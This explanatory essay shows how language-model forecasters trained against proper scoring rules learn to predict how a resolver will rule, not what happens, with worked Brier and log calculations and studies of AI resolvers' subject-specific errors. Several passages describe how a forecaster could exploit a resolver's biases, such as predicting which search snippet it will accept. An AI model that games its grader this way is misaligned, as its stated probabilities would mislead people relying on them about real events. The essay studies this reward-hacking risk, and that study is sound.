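# When AI forecasters learn to predict how a question will be resolved instead of what will happen

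## Forecasting questions, resolutions and scores

A forecasting question asks whether something will happen by a stated date, and forecasters answer with a probability. After that date, someone records an answer, and a formula scores the probability against it. On the websites Metaculus and Manifold, members of the public make forecasts for points or play money, and sometimes for prizes. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the recorded answer, and the price of a contract serves as a probability.

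In recent years researchers have also turned language models into forecasters. The model reads a question and some news and outputs a probability, and its developers improve it by training it on past questions. These questions are convenient for training because they come with answers, so nobody has to grade the model's reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes resolved events as a supply of automated ground-truth labels. The labels are ground truth only to the extent that the recorded answers match what happened. A person, a committee, a vote or another AI model decides each answer using written rules that may be vague or measure the wrong thing, and the decision can be wrong. A forecaster trained on those decisions may become good at predicting them. How much this differs from being good at predicting events depends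 on what kinds of mistakes the deciders make and how well the forecaster can predict those mistakes.

### From question to ruling

In an invented example, the crews of a country's island ferries have been on strike since May, and the question "Will the ferry strike end before 1 July?" is posted on 10 June. The resolution criteria below the title are the written rules that define what counts as yes and which sources are used to decide. For this question to resolve yes, the transport ministry must announce on its website before 1 July that the union and the ferry operator have signed an agreement.

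Metaculus staff write many of the platform's questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording. They use Metaculus' *Question checklist* to confirm, among other things, that the headline claim is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. The ferry question should fail that check, since a strike can end without any notice from a ministry. If it is published anyway, forecasters enter their probabilities and can revise them until the question closes. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract between forecasters and the platform, and the criteria take precedence where the background text conflicts with them. Administrators can clarify an open question, but they weigh this against the harm to people who have already forecast based on a different reading.

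In July somebody has to decide how the question resolves. That decision is the resolution, or ruling, and whoever makes it is the resolver. On Metaculus only administrators can resolve public questions. Besides yes or no, they can rule "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, or annul the question when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Neither produces a score. For a few highly important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority over the answer. Administrators can reverse a ruling later found to be mistaken. On Manifold the user who created the question normally resolves it. If that user has gone missing and the criteria allow several readings, moderators can resolve the question, but three of them must agree.

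### The Brier score and the log score

Say a forecaster put the ferry question at 70%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the recorded answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A yes gives (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a no gives (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49; lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded answer. A yes gives ln 0.7, about −0.36, and a no gives ln 0.3, about −1.20; higher is better, and zero is perfect. The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%, because the Brier score on a yes-or-no question is never worse than 1, while the log score has no lower limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

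Both scores are proper, so a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the probability it believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports P when the outcome follows the distribution Q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) is at least as large as S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when P = Q. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

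If a forecaster believes the probability is b and reports q, the expected Brier score is b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q², which equals (q − b)² + b(1 − b). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when q = b, so reporting b gives the lowest expected score, which is the best one. For a belief of 70%, the expected scores are as follows.

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
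|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |

Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. One such formula sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. Metaculus uses the example of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest report of about 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a report of 5% earns 0.80, so forecasters can score higher by exaggerating.

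Properness guarantees less than the word suggests. It holds on average, so an honest forecaster can still score badly on any single question. It also doesn't make beliefs accurate. A forecaster with a foolish belief still expects to score best by reporting it. And the guarantee applies to whatever outcome goes into the formula. For a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, the difference between the actual temperature and the thermometer reading is usually too small to matter. For the ferry question, the outcome in the formula is an administrator's ruling, so the report with the best expected score is the probability of that ruling.

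### Three things a forecast can be about

An islander who reads the headline wants to know whether the boats will be running. The criteria define something else, a ministry announcement of a signed agreement. The score depends on a further fact, namely what the administrator records. A well-informed forecaster in mid-June could hold a different probability for each:

- 80% that the strike will be over before 1 July, as an ordinary reader would understand it;
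- 60% that the ministry will post the required notice in time, since ministries are slow;
- 70% that the question will resolve yes, since this administrator has accepted newspaper reports before when an official source lagged.

None of these numbers is a mistake, and the forecaster can enter only one of them.

The event, the criteria and the administrator's ruling can differ. Suppose the crews return to work on 25 June, the two sides sign on 30 June, the newspapers report it that evening, and the ministry posts its notice on 2 July. The answer is then yes for the islander but no under the criteria. The administrator may apply the criteria literally and rule no, or may decide that everyone had the signature in mind and rule yes. If instead union leaders sign on 20 June, the ministry announces it the same day and the crews refuse to go back, the criteria are met even though the boats stay in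 port. An administrator who overlooks the notice will rule no, however clear the criteria were.

The criteria leave some cases unsettled. For example, if the two sides sign a truce for the summer only, it may be unclear whether that counts as "an agreement". The resolver then has discretion, the freedom to choose the answer. Real markets also get stuck on such cases. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported a dispute over whether an interim deal satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace.

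The variable Y represents the event, with Y = 1 if it happens and Y = 0 if it does not. Z represents the resolution, with Z = 1 for a ruling of yes and Z = 0 for a ruling of no. The event probability p is the chance that Y = 1 given what the forecaster can know, and the ruling probability r is the chance that Z = 1 given the same information. When the headline and the criteria describe different events, the definition of Y must specify which one it refers to. In the ferry example, p is 0.8 if Y follows the islander's reading and 0.6 if it follows the criteria, while r is 0.7 in both cases.

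The choice of reading affects who is at fault. The question writer causes any gap between the headline and the criteria, which even a perfectly accurate resolver would leave in place, while the resolver causes any gap between the criteria and the ruling. A related difficulty concerns sources. Some questions are meant to track what a particular organisation publishes, and others use the publication only as an acceptable approximation to the truth, as with a count of COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC", the US public health agency. Metaculus acknowledges that it is often unclear which the writer intended.

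### Training a model on resolved questions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by grading several of its answers with a formula and making the better-graded ones more likely in future. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, apply a simple form of it to forecasting. The model receives a question and information from before a cutoff date, then writes several separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Each chain's reward is its score against the recorded answer, with the Brier score made negative so that higher is better. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each reward, reinforcing the chains that beat the average and weakening the rest. Suppose a model answers the ferry question with 50%, 70% and 90%. If the recorded answer is yes, the rewards are −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, the average is about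 −0.12, and training most strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to 90%. If the recorded answer is no, the rewards are −0.25, −0.49 and −0.81, and training most strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to 50%. The boats, the signature and the date of the notice affect these rewards only through the ruling.

Papers on such training mostly use one symbol where the ferry example needs two. Turtel and colleagues write y = 1 when "the event occurred", and a few paragraphs later explain that an external resolver assigns y from later evidence. They exclude questions that cannot be resolved unambiguously, which removes some of the errors but not the resolver's confident mistakes. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on Polymarket events, also uses the resolution criterion to specify how the "realized outcome" Y is determined. This shorthand is harmless as long as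 Y and Z agree.

### Where the worry comes from

Human forecasters noticed the problem well before anyone trained a model this way. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, which came out of a 2021 fellowship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Gil separates ambiguous questions, where it is unclear how to rule, from misaligned ones. Gil's example of an ambiguous question is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. It turned out to be unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered, and even the arbiter who settled the bet remained unsure of the answer. Gil writes that on such questions forecasters may have to predict the arbiter's ruling instead of what they were asked about, but that if the intent is plain and the arbiter trustworthy, they can forecast the intent and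 ignore the arbiter.

A misaligned question may be clear and still miss what the asker cares about. The exchange Tradesports once ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, to be confirmed by the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the department declined to confirm it, and the contract resolved no. Gil notes that the traders had apparently forecast the launch itself, so they lost money while the asker got informative prices. Had they foreseen that the department would stay silent, they would have kept their money, but the asker would have received a forecast of the Pentagon's press policy instead of the launch.

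Tighter rules alone do not remove the conflict. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, attributes it to different interests, since predictors want clear rules while people who read the predictions want the question to stay true to its intent. A question about COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could have clear rules but end up measuring how fast laboratories rolled out tests. Gil sees the same trade-off and thinks some looseness can be worthwhile if people trust the arbiter, though that is a big condition. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, one forecaster objects that wording clear to some readers is unclear to others.

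*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) compares the flaws of forecasting platforms to alignment problems in AI. In its account, society wants accurate probabilities, the platform chooses a formula to measure accuracy, and forecasters pursue whatever actually rewards them. A poorly chosen formula resembles an outer alignment problem, in which the objective that designers write down differs from the one they intend. When forecasters pursue something other than a good score under that formula, the problem more loosely resembles an inner alignment problem, in which the trained system pursues a different objective from the written one.

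Good Judgment Open, a popular forecasting platform, weighted the Brier score by how much of a question's lifetime a forecaster had covered, in a way that gave too much weight to questions that resolved early. Sempere and Lawsen show that under this rule, a forecaster who believed an event had a 10% chance could do best by entering 74%. They also simulated a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three forecasters. A perfect predictor won a prize 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 16.2% of the time after distorting one of them.

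Sempere and Lawsen take the recorded answers as given. Their scheme therefore does not cover the problem of wrong or discretionary rulings, which a better scoring formula would not fix. They also note a limit to their comparison, which is that platforms do not train people from scratch but only offer incentives to people who already have their own aims. A volunteer may answer in the spirit of a question because the subject interests them, regardless of the effect on their score. This reservation applies much less to a language model whose developers use the score directly to shape its forecasting.

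## What a proper scoring rule rewards when resolutions can be wrong

Suppose a forecasting platform has fixed every flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found in scoring formulas, but its administrators sometimes record the wrong answer. Two error rates are enough to work out which probability a forecaster should enter. The false-yes rate, e0, is how often the administrators record yes when the event did not happen, and the missed-yes rate, e1, is how often they record no when it did.

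### From the event probability to the ruling probability

A ruling of yes can come about in two ways. The event may happen, with probability p, and the resolver record it correctly, with probability 1 − e1. Or the event may fail to happen, with probability 1 − p, and the resolver say yes anyway, with probability e0. Adding the two gives the ruling probability:

r = (1 − e1)p + e0(1 − p) = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p

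In the ferry example, let Y follow the criteria, so that p is 60%. Suppose the administrator never overlooks a ministry notice, but rules yes based on newspaper reports in a quarter of the cases where no notice appears in time. Then e1 is 0, e0 is 0.25, and r = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, the figure the well-informed forecaster had in mind.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the same formula for programs that learn to classify examples from labels that are sometimes wrong. They let both error rates differ from one example to the next. The formula therefore holds for each question separately, even when errors aren't random, provided e0 and e1 are the rates for questions that look like that one to the forecaster.

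The probability of a yes ruling, r, differs from the probability of the event, p, by r − p = e0(1 − p) − e1p, which is the chance of a false yes minus the chance of a missed yes. When these two chances are equal, r equals p even though some rulings are still wrong. If the error rates e0 and e1 are both 5%, r equals p only at 50%. Everywhere else r is closer to 50% than p is, so a p of 90% gives an r of 86%, and a p of 10% gives an r of 14%. If the resolver makes only false-yes errors, r is higher than p whenever p is below 100%.

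### The report with the best expected score

If the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score against the ruling is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

This is the earlier formula with r in place of the forecaster's belief b, so the best report is the ruling probability. A forecaster who reports the event probability instead scores worse by (p − r)² on average. On the ferry question, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 60% gives 0.22.

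Under the log score, the expected score of a report q is r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q), which is also highest at q = r. Reporting p lowers it by

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the relative entropy of r from p, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With natural logarithms, it is 0.022 nats on the ferry question. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) sets out the general pattern, in which every strictly proper rule has its own measure of how far a report lies from the true distribution of the scored outcome, and a report loses that amount on average. Switching to another strictly proper rule changes the size of the loss but doesn't remove it.

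A proper scoring rule remains proper when resolutions can be wrong, but it rewards reporting the probability of the recorded answer rather than of the event itself. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the effect differently, writing that errors in the recorded answers make scoring rules "not strictly proper". Their calculation is sound, though. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the resolver flips every answer with the same probability, η. They then compare a forecaster who always reports the true probability, p, with one who reports p but never goes below some floor t or above 1 − t. The second forecaster gets the better log score, and the best floor is 2η/(1 + 2η). With 5% of answers flipped, the floor is about 9% and the gain is 2η − ln(1 + 2η), or about 0.0047 nats per question.

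The floor helps because it moves the most extreme reports towards r. Reporting r on every question gains about 0.0069 nats under the same assumptions, and no other strategy does better, because the log score is still strictly proper for the rulings. But the rulings don't always match the events.

Weather forecasters face the same problem, because they check forecasts against imperfect measurements. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) defines a proper score as one under which no forecast can beat the distribution of the recorded observations on average. It also cites a 2017 result by Ferro that errors in the record can change which of two forecasts ranks higher. Ferro's corrected scores are still used, for instance in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), where two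 standard records of past weather disagree.

Even perfect training would therefore leave this gap in an AI forecaster's predictions. Ye and colleagues distinguish an information gap, where a model has gathered too little evidence, from a reporting gap, where its stated probability differs from what its evidence supports. A model could close both and still enter 70% on the ferry question when the chance of a timely notice is 60%. More training on the same administrator's rulings would only make it more confident in the 70%.

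Suppose an event has probability p and the question about it has probability r of resolving yes. Measured against the event, the expected Brier score of a report q is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so reporting r instead of p makes it worse by (r − p)². This loss in accuracy for a reader who wants to know about the event equals the forecaster's expected gain when the report is scored against the resolution.

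### Scattered and concentrated errors

How much a forecaster can gain by predicting rulings instead of events depends on how the resolver's errors are distributed as well as on how many there are. If the event probability is 90% on every question, a forecaster who always reports 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09 when all the rulings are correct. If the resolver gets 5% of the rulings wrong, the expected score rises to 0.122, whichever questions the errors fall on.

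Suppose first that every ruling has the same 5% chance of being wrong. Then r is 0.86 on every question. A forecaster that enters 86% instead of 90% improves its expected score by (0.90 − 0.86)² = 0.0016, to 0.1204. The errors add 0.032 to the expected score of a forecaster that enters 90%, and modeling the resolver perfectly removes only a twentieth of that increase.

Now suppose the resolver always reverses the answer on an identifiable 5% of questions, perhaps because they all depend on a database whose columns it misreads, and is right on all the others. On the reversed questions, r is 0.1 even though the event happens 90% of the time, so a forecaster who enters 10% instead of 90% gains 0.8² = 0.64 per question. Averaged over the whole set, the gain is 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032, which brings the score back to 0.09.

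Between these extremes, the resolver may be unreliable, but not always wrong, on a recognisable group of questions. In the table, the overall error rate stays at 5% and only the size of the group changes.

| Share of questions where errors occur | Error rate on those questions | Ruling probability there | Average Brier gain | Average log gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 86% | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
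| One in five | 25% | 70% | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| One in ten | 50% | 50% | 0.016 | 0.051 |
| One in twenty | 100% | 10% | 0.032 | 0.088 |

The Brier gain grows this way because the expected penalty for reporting p instead of r is the square of the gap between them. If the same number of errors falls on half as many questions, the gap on those questions doubles and the gain on each quadruples, so the average gain over the whole set doubles. A forecaster can get this larger gain only by recognising which questions are in the error-prone group. One who knows only that 5% of rulings are wrong, and so reports 86% on every question, gains 0.0016 in every row of the table.

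Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested leading models of late 2025 on 1,499 questions. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149, a gap of 0.015. The gain from modelling scattered errors is about a tenth of that gap, but the gain from modelling fully concentrated errors is more than twice as large as the gap. In principle, a forecaster could therefore overtake a clearly better one by modelling the resolver's errors.

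An error rate of 5% is realistic for automated resolvers. Bosse and colleagues estimate 4.9% for theirs, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%, and Paleka and colleagues cite 1–5% for questions resolved with the search tool Perplexity. However, only two of the four errors behind the 4.9% estimate were wrong yes-or-no answers, and the other two were questions the resolver should have annulled. If 2% of rulings reversed the true answer and all of them were recognisable, the average gain in the worked case would be 0.013.

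The assumption that p is always 90% also inflates the figures. When the two error rates are equal, the gain is proportional to (1 − 2p)², which is 0.64 at 90% and zero at 50%, where reversing the ruling leaves its probability unchanged. If event probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 5% error rate would produce an average gain of about 0.0008 for scattered errors and 0.017 for fully concentrated ones. The concentrated gain would still slightly exceed the gap between the two models.

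### Why the log score pays more near 0% and 100%

Suppose an event has probability p, but its question has probability r of resolving yes. If p and r differ by four percentage points, a forecaster who reports p instead of r adds 0.0016 to their expected Brier penalty, wherever the gap falls on the scale. The log score depends on ratios between probabilities, so the same gap adds a larger expected penalty towards the ends of the scale. It adds 0.003 nats when p is 50% and r is 54%, 0.008 when p is 90% and r is 86%, and 0.041 when p is 1% and r is 5%.

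Forecasters have the most reason to allow for resolver error when an event is very unlikely. Suppose an event has a one in a thousand chance of happening, and the resolver wrongly says yes to just under 5% of such questions. The probability of a yes resolution, r, is then about 0.05. A forecaster who reports 5% instead of 0.1% gains, on average, 0.049² = 0.0024 under the Brier score and about 0.15 nats under the log score. In the log score case, the higher report gains ln 50, or 3.9 nats, on the one question in twenty that resolves yes, and loses about 0.05 nats on each of the other nineteen.

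As p gets smaller, the Brier gain cannot exceed 0.0025, but the log gain grows without limit. When p is one in ten thousand, the log gain is 0.26 nats, and each further tenfold decrease in p adds about 0.12. A forecaster who enters exactly zero gets a log score of minus infinity if one such question resolves yes. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) mentions critics who object to this penalty when an event given zero probability happens, but a forecaster can also incur it through a mistaken resolution when the event has not happened.

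The log score also encourages a forecaster who is unsure about the resolver to assume more errors rather than fewer. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* compares pairs of forecasts that miss the target by the same amount in opposite directions, and finds that the less confident one gets a better expected log score. If the ruling probability is 5%, the expected penalty is 0.041 nats for reporting 1% and 0.011 for reporting 9%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.0016 for either report.

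Developers can limit these effects by restricting the range of forecasts. Turtel and colleagues clip every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the log reward from falling below about −6.9. The one-in-a-thousand event in the example is therefore at the lowest probability their training allows, but the log reward still gives the model a substantial incentive to allow for the resolver's errors. Training with that reward improved their model's log score on new questions by 0.045 nats on average, and allowing for the resolver's errors would improve it by about as much if three in ten questions were like the example. Training with the Brier reward improved the Brier score by 0.021, and allowing for the resolver's errors would improve it by only a ninth of that even if every question were like the example.

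The Brier score is therefore the safer choice when errors are small, scattered and on unlikely events. It protects much less against concentrated errors, because a forecaster who recognises a reversed question still gains 0.64 on it in the worked case.

### Recovering the event probability

If a forecaster has learned to report r, a reader who knows both error rates can work backwards to p:

p = (r − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

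For a report of 86% and error rates of 5%, the formula gives 0.81/0.90, or 90%. Menon and colleagues require e0 + e1 to be below 1, which ensures that a yes ruling is more likely when the event has happened than when it has not. If the sum is 1, as when the resolver tosses a fair coin, r equals e0 whatever p is, and the formula divides by zero. Liu and Chen prove that the ruling carries no information about the event if and only if the sum is 1.

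If the two error rates add up to more than 1, a yes ruling is evidence that the event didn't happen, but a reader who knows the rates can still use the rulings. On the reversed questions in the worked case, both rates are 100%, and the formula correctly turns 10% into 90%. A reader who doesn't know the rates needs outside information to rule out such a reversal, because a resolver who swaps every yes and no can produce the same record as an accurate resolver would if the events had gone the other way.

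Even when the formula applies, it can magnify small mistakes. With a false-yes rate of 20% and a missed-yes rate of 30%, it doubles any error in r. The problem is worse for long shots. Suppose the forecaster reports 5% and the resolver never misses a yes. The event probability is then about 0.1% if the false-yes rate is 4.9%, but about 1% if the rate is 4%. A human check of 100 rulings, which is what Bosse and colleagues had, is far too small to distinguish between those two rates.

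Often the reader doesn't know the resolver's error rates. Suppose they are the same for every question, and that 30% of the events in a large set happened and 30% of the questions resolved yes. These figures are consistent with a resolver that makes no errors, but also with one that has a false-yes rate of 15% and a missed-yes rate of 35%, since 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. A report of 45% then means an event probability of 45% with the first resolver and 60% with the second, so the reader can't tell whether the event is more likely than not.

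In *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove that when error rates are constant but unknown, rulings can be used to determine which answer is more likely only if there are two possible answers and each is true exactly half the time. Forecasting questions rarely meet that condition. In the training data of Turtel and colleagues, 27% of questions resolved yes. A reader who knows nothing about the resolver's errors also can't tell from the rulings whether the true share is one half.

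If some questions have near-certain answers, constant error rates can be estimated from the rulings alone. In the example with 15% and 35% error rates, r can never fall below 15% or rise above 65%, so a single well-founded ruling probability of 5% would exclude those error rates. More generally, if the set includes events that were certain to happen and others that were certain not to, the lowest ruling probability equals e0 and the highest equals 1 − e1. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) relies on such clear-cut examples to single out one solution. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, Van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) also estimates constant error rates from the corrupted labels alone. The assumption of constant error rates is weak for forecasting questions, because a resolver probably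 makes fewer mistakes on obvious cases than on disputed ones. Error rates measured on the obvious cases would then be too low for the rest.

When error rates vary between questions and the reader cannot see how, correcting a forecast with the average rate can move it further from the event probability. In the concentrated case, the forecaster recognizes a question whose ruling will be reversed and enters 10% because the event probability is 90%. A reader who knows only that 5% of rulings are wrong puts 5% into the formula for both rates and gets 5.6%. The average would be the right figure if the forecaster could not tell the questions apart either, because its report would then reflect the average too.

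Error rates that vary between questions can also change the order of the forecasts. Suppose one event has a 30% chance and a resolver who makes no mistakes on that topic, while another has a 20% chance and a resolver who errs a quarter of the time in both directions. The ruling probabilities are 30% and 35%, so the less likely event appears more likely. Menon and colleagues show that if the two error rates are equal on each question and below one half, r is above 50% exactly when p is. For any other threshold, the reader needs to know the error rate for that question. A reader who wants to act whenever the event probability exceeds 10% needs a threshold of 14% for the reported forecast if the resolver errs 5% of the time in both directions, and 26% if it errs 20% of the time.

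They also find conditions under which the whole order survives, chiefly that errors are most common when the event's probability is near 50% and become rarer as it approaches 0% or 100%. This fits the labelling of blurred images, where people make the most mistakes on the images that are hardest to classify. It fits forecasting less well. A close election is hard to predict but easy to rule on once officials have counted the votes, while a truce that everyone expects can still leave an administrator unsure whether it counts as an agreement.

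## Which resolution errors a forecaster can learn

The calculations so far took the resolver's error rates as given. In training, a forecaster has to infer them from past rulings, and how well it can do so depends on what causes the errors. Errors may occur at random, depend only on whether the true answer is yes or no, or depend on something the forecaster can see, such as the question's topic. Research on learning from faulty labels uses the same three models, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) calls symmetric, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise. In forecasting, rulings can also depend on the resolver's discretion.

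### From random slips to predictable mistakes

If an administrator clicks the wrong button at random in one of every twenty rulings, a forecaster can learn how often this happens, but not which questions it will affect. Even learning the rate takes a lot of data. For events that have a 90% chance of happening, these errors lower the share of yes rulings by only four points, and the forecaster needs about 300 resolved questions before that gap reaches two standard errors.

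A forecaster can learn a little more from errors that depend only on the true answer. Suppose a resolver searches the news, rules yes if it finds a report of the event and no otherwise, and misses one true yes in ten whatever the subject. An event with probability p is then ruled a yes with probability 0.9p, so the forecaster learns to enter 81% for an event with a 90% chance and 9% for one with a 10% chance. It still can't tell which questions will be resolved wrongly, except by judging which events are likely to happen. Such errors are probably rare, because a search misses events in some subjects more often than in others.

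Suppose the resolver finds every election result but never finds a notice in an obscure government register. If the notices appear half the time, a reliable resolver would rule no on five such questions in a row only 3% of the time, so a handful of rulings is enough to reveal the problem. The forecaster only needs to learn that questions about the register resolve no, even if it never works out that the resolver is failing.

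Menon and colleagues prove a limit on the damage when resolution errors are equally likely in both directions and have a probability below one half on every question. They measure a forecaster's excess mistakes, meaning how many more wrong yes-or-no calls it makes than the best possible forecaster. Its excess mistakes about events are at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess mistakes about rulings, where ρ is the highest error rate on any question. This factor is 2 if ρ is 25% and 10 if ρ is 45%. The guarantee doesn't cover the register, because the resolver misses every yes.

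A forecaster can only use features that it sees before it makes its forecast. A US government shutdown stopped the data collection that one of Bosse and colleagues' questions relied on, and nothing in the question's wording would have revealed this. Wording may be a weak guide in other cases too. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether four language models could predict from the rules alone which Polymarket markets traders would dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. A disputed market hasn't necessarily been resolved wrongly, and the models had only twelve examples instead of thousands to train on. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that troublesome questions are easy to spot.

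Where the resolver has discretion, a forecaster can learn the resolver's habits. One administrator may count a summer truce as "an agreement", while another may insist on a permanent settlement. Borderline cases are uncommon, so a forecaster may need many rulings to learn such a habit, unless the resolver applies it to every question. Bosse and colleagues prompt their AI resolver to be "extremely literal" and to put the criteria above any reasonable interpretation of the question. A forecaster trained on its rulings would have reason to read every question the same way.

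What a forecaster learns about one resolver may not apply to another. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website within a set period. Gemini 3 Pro resolved the question using the current page, because its "last updated" date was in the right range. Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either judged the answer impossible to verify or found archived copies of the page from the period.

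### How AI resolvers go wrong

AI resolvers appeal to developers because people take a long time to resolve questions carefully. Even with AI assistance, Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question by hand. Their automated system gives each question to three Gemini 3 Pro agents with web access, one of which has a different prompt. If the three disagree, an Opus 4.5 agent decides the resolution.

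The three agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. The two with identical prompts disagreed on 70, or 4.7%, presumably because of chance differences in how they searched and reasoned. The third agent, which had a different prompt, disagreed with each of them on about 100. When only two of the three agreed, Opus 4.5 overruled them about a quarter of the time.

The 4.9% error estimate comes from an expert forecaster's check of 100 rulings. The two wrong answers went in opposite directions, and the system annulled only one of the three questions the expert would have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all their questions, or about 58, should have been annulled (95% interval about 16 to 126). The system annulled five, and Opus 4.5 made the decision each time. Gemini 3 Pro alone would have annulled none, because it tended to accept search snippets without checking whether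 the criteria allowed the source.

A forecaster could learn to exploit this bias. If the named source never publishes the required figure, the resolver may rule based on a snippet from another source, and the forecaster then gets the best expected score by predicting which answer that snippet will support.

The agents also had trouble with events that attract little coverage. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or entities linked to Venezuela to its list in the last eleven weeks of 2025. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Most AI agents that Bosse and colleagues had tried also struggled to fill in forms, use a website's search bar or extract figures from long PDF documents. A forecaster can often tell from the resolution criteria that finding the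 answer will require one of these tasks.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. They attribute this to large institutions being slow, which is probably most of the explanation. But a resolver that overlooks obscure official notices would produce the same pattern, and a forecaster trained on its rulings would learn to answer no in either case.

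*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured how often AI resolvers fail on different subjects. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 Nano (labeled GPT-4o in the results tables) each ruled on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. For each question, all three models read the same packet of up to ten web pages. Each model alone matched Kalshi's ruling 81% to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence matched it 83.4% of the time.

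The table's last column shows the probability that a forecaster trained on the weighted vote would learn to give an event with a 90% chance of happening, calculated using the formula for r. The calculation assumes that Kalshi's rulings are correct and that the models' errors are equally likely in both directions.

| Subject | Questions | Weighted vote matches Kalshi | Ruling probability for a 90% event |
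|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% | 85% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 84% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 83% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 74% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 63% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 56% |

The forecaster only has to recognise a question's subject to learn these differences, and the subject is usually clear from the title. The figures for the smaller categories are rough. The companies category has 50 questions, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%. Its measured rate was 68.0% when Kota had the models discuss their answers before voting.

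All three models were small or inexpensive, so stronger resolvers would probably make fewer errors, but accuracy also varied by subject in another test. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) tested a resolver built on GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. It matched the recorded result 99.7% of the time in sports, 85.0% in crypto and 84.3% in politics. It made errors with the order of events and with counting, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Chainlink, which sells data services to blockchain applications, ran the test and included only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which tend to get more press coverage. This resolver's error rate in crypto was 15%, compared with 34% for Kota's, so a forecaster that had adapted to Kota's resolver would overcorrect for this one.

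People have resolved questions more accurately than these models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that 98.2% of the answers people submitted to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's markets, were accurate, compared with 89.3% for GPT-4o in the Chainlink test.

An "error" in Kota's test means a disagreement with Kalshi. Kalshi's staff check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee handles ambiguous cases, but both can make mistakes. Kota's test also counts it as an error if the models read vague criteria differently from the committee. The Chainlink test has the same limitation. The hand check by Bosse and colleagues comes closer to measuring errors about what happened, although it relies on one expert and 100 questions.

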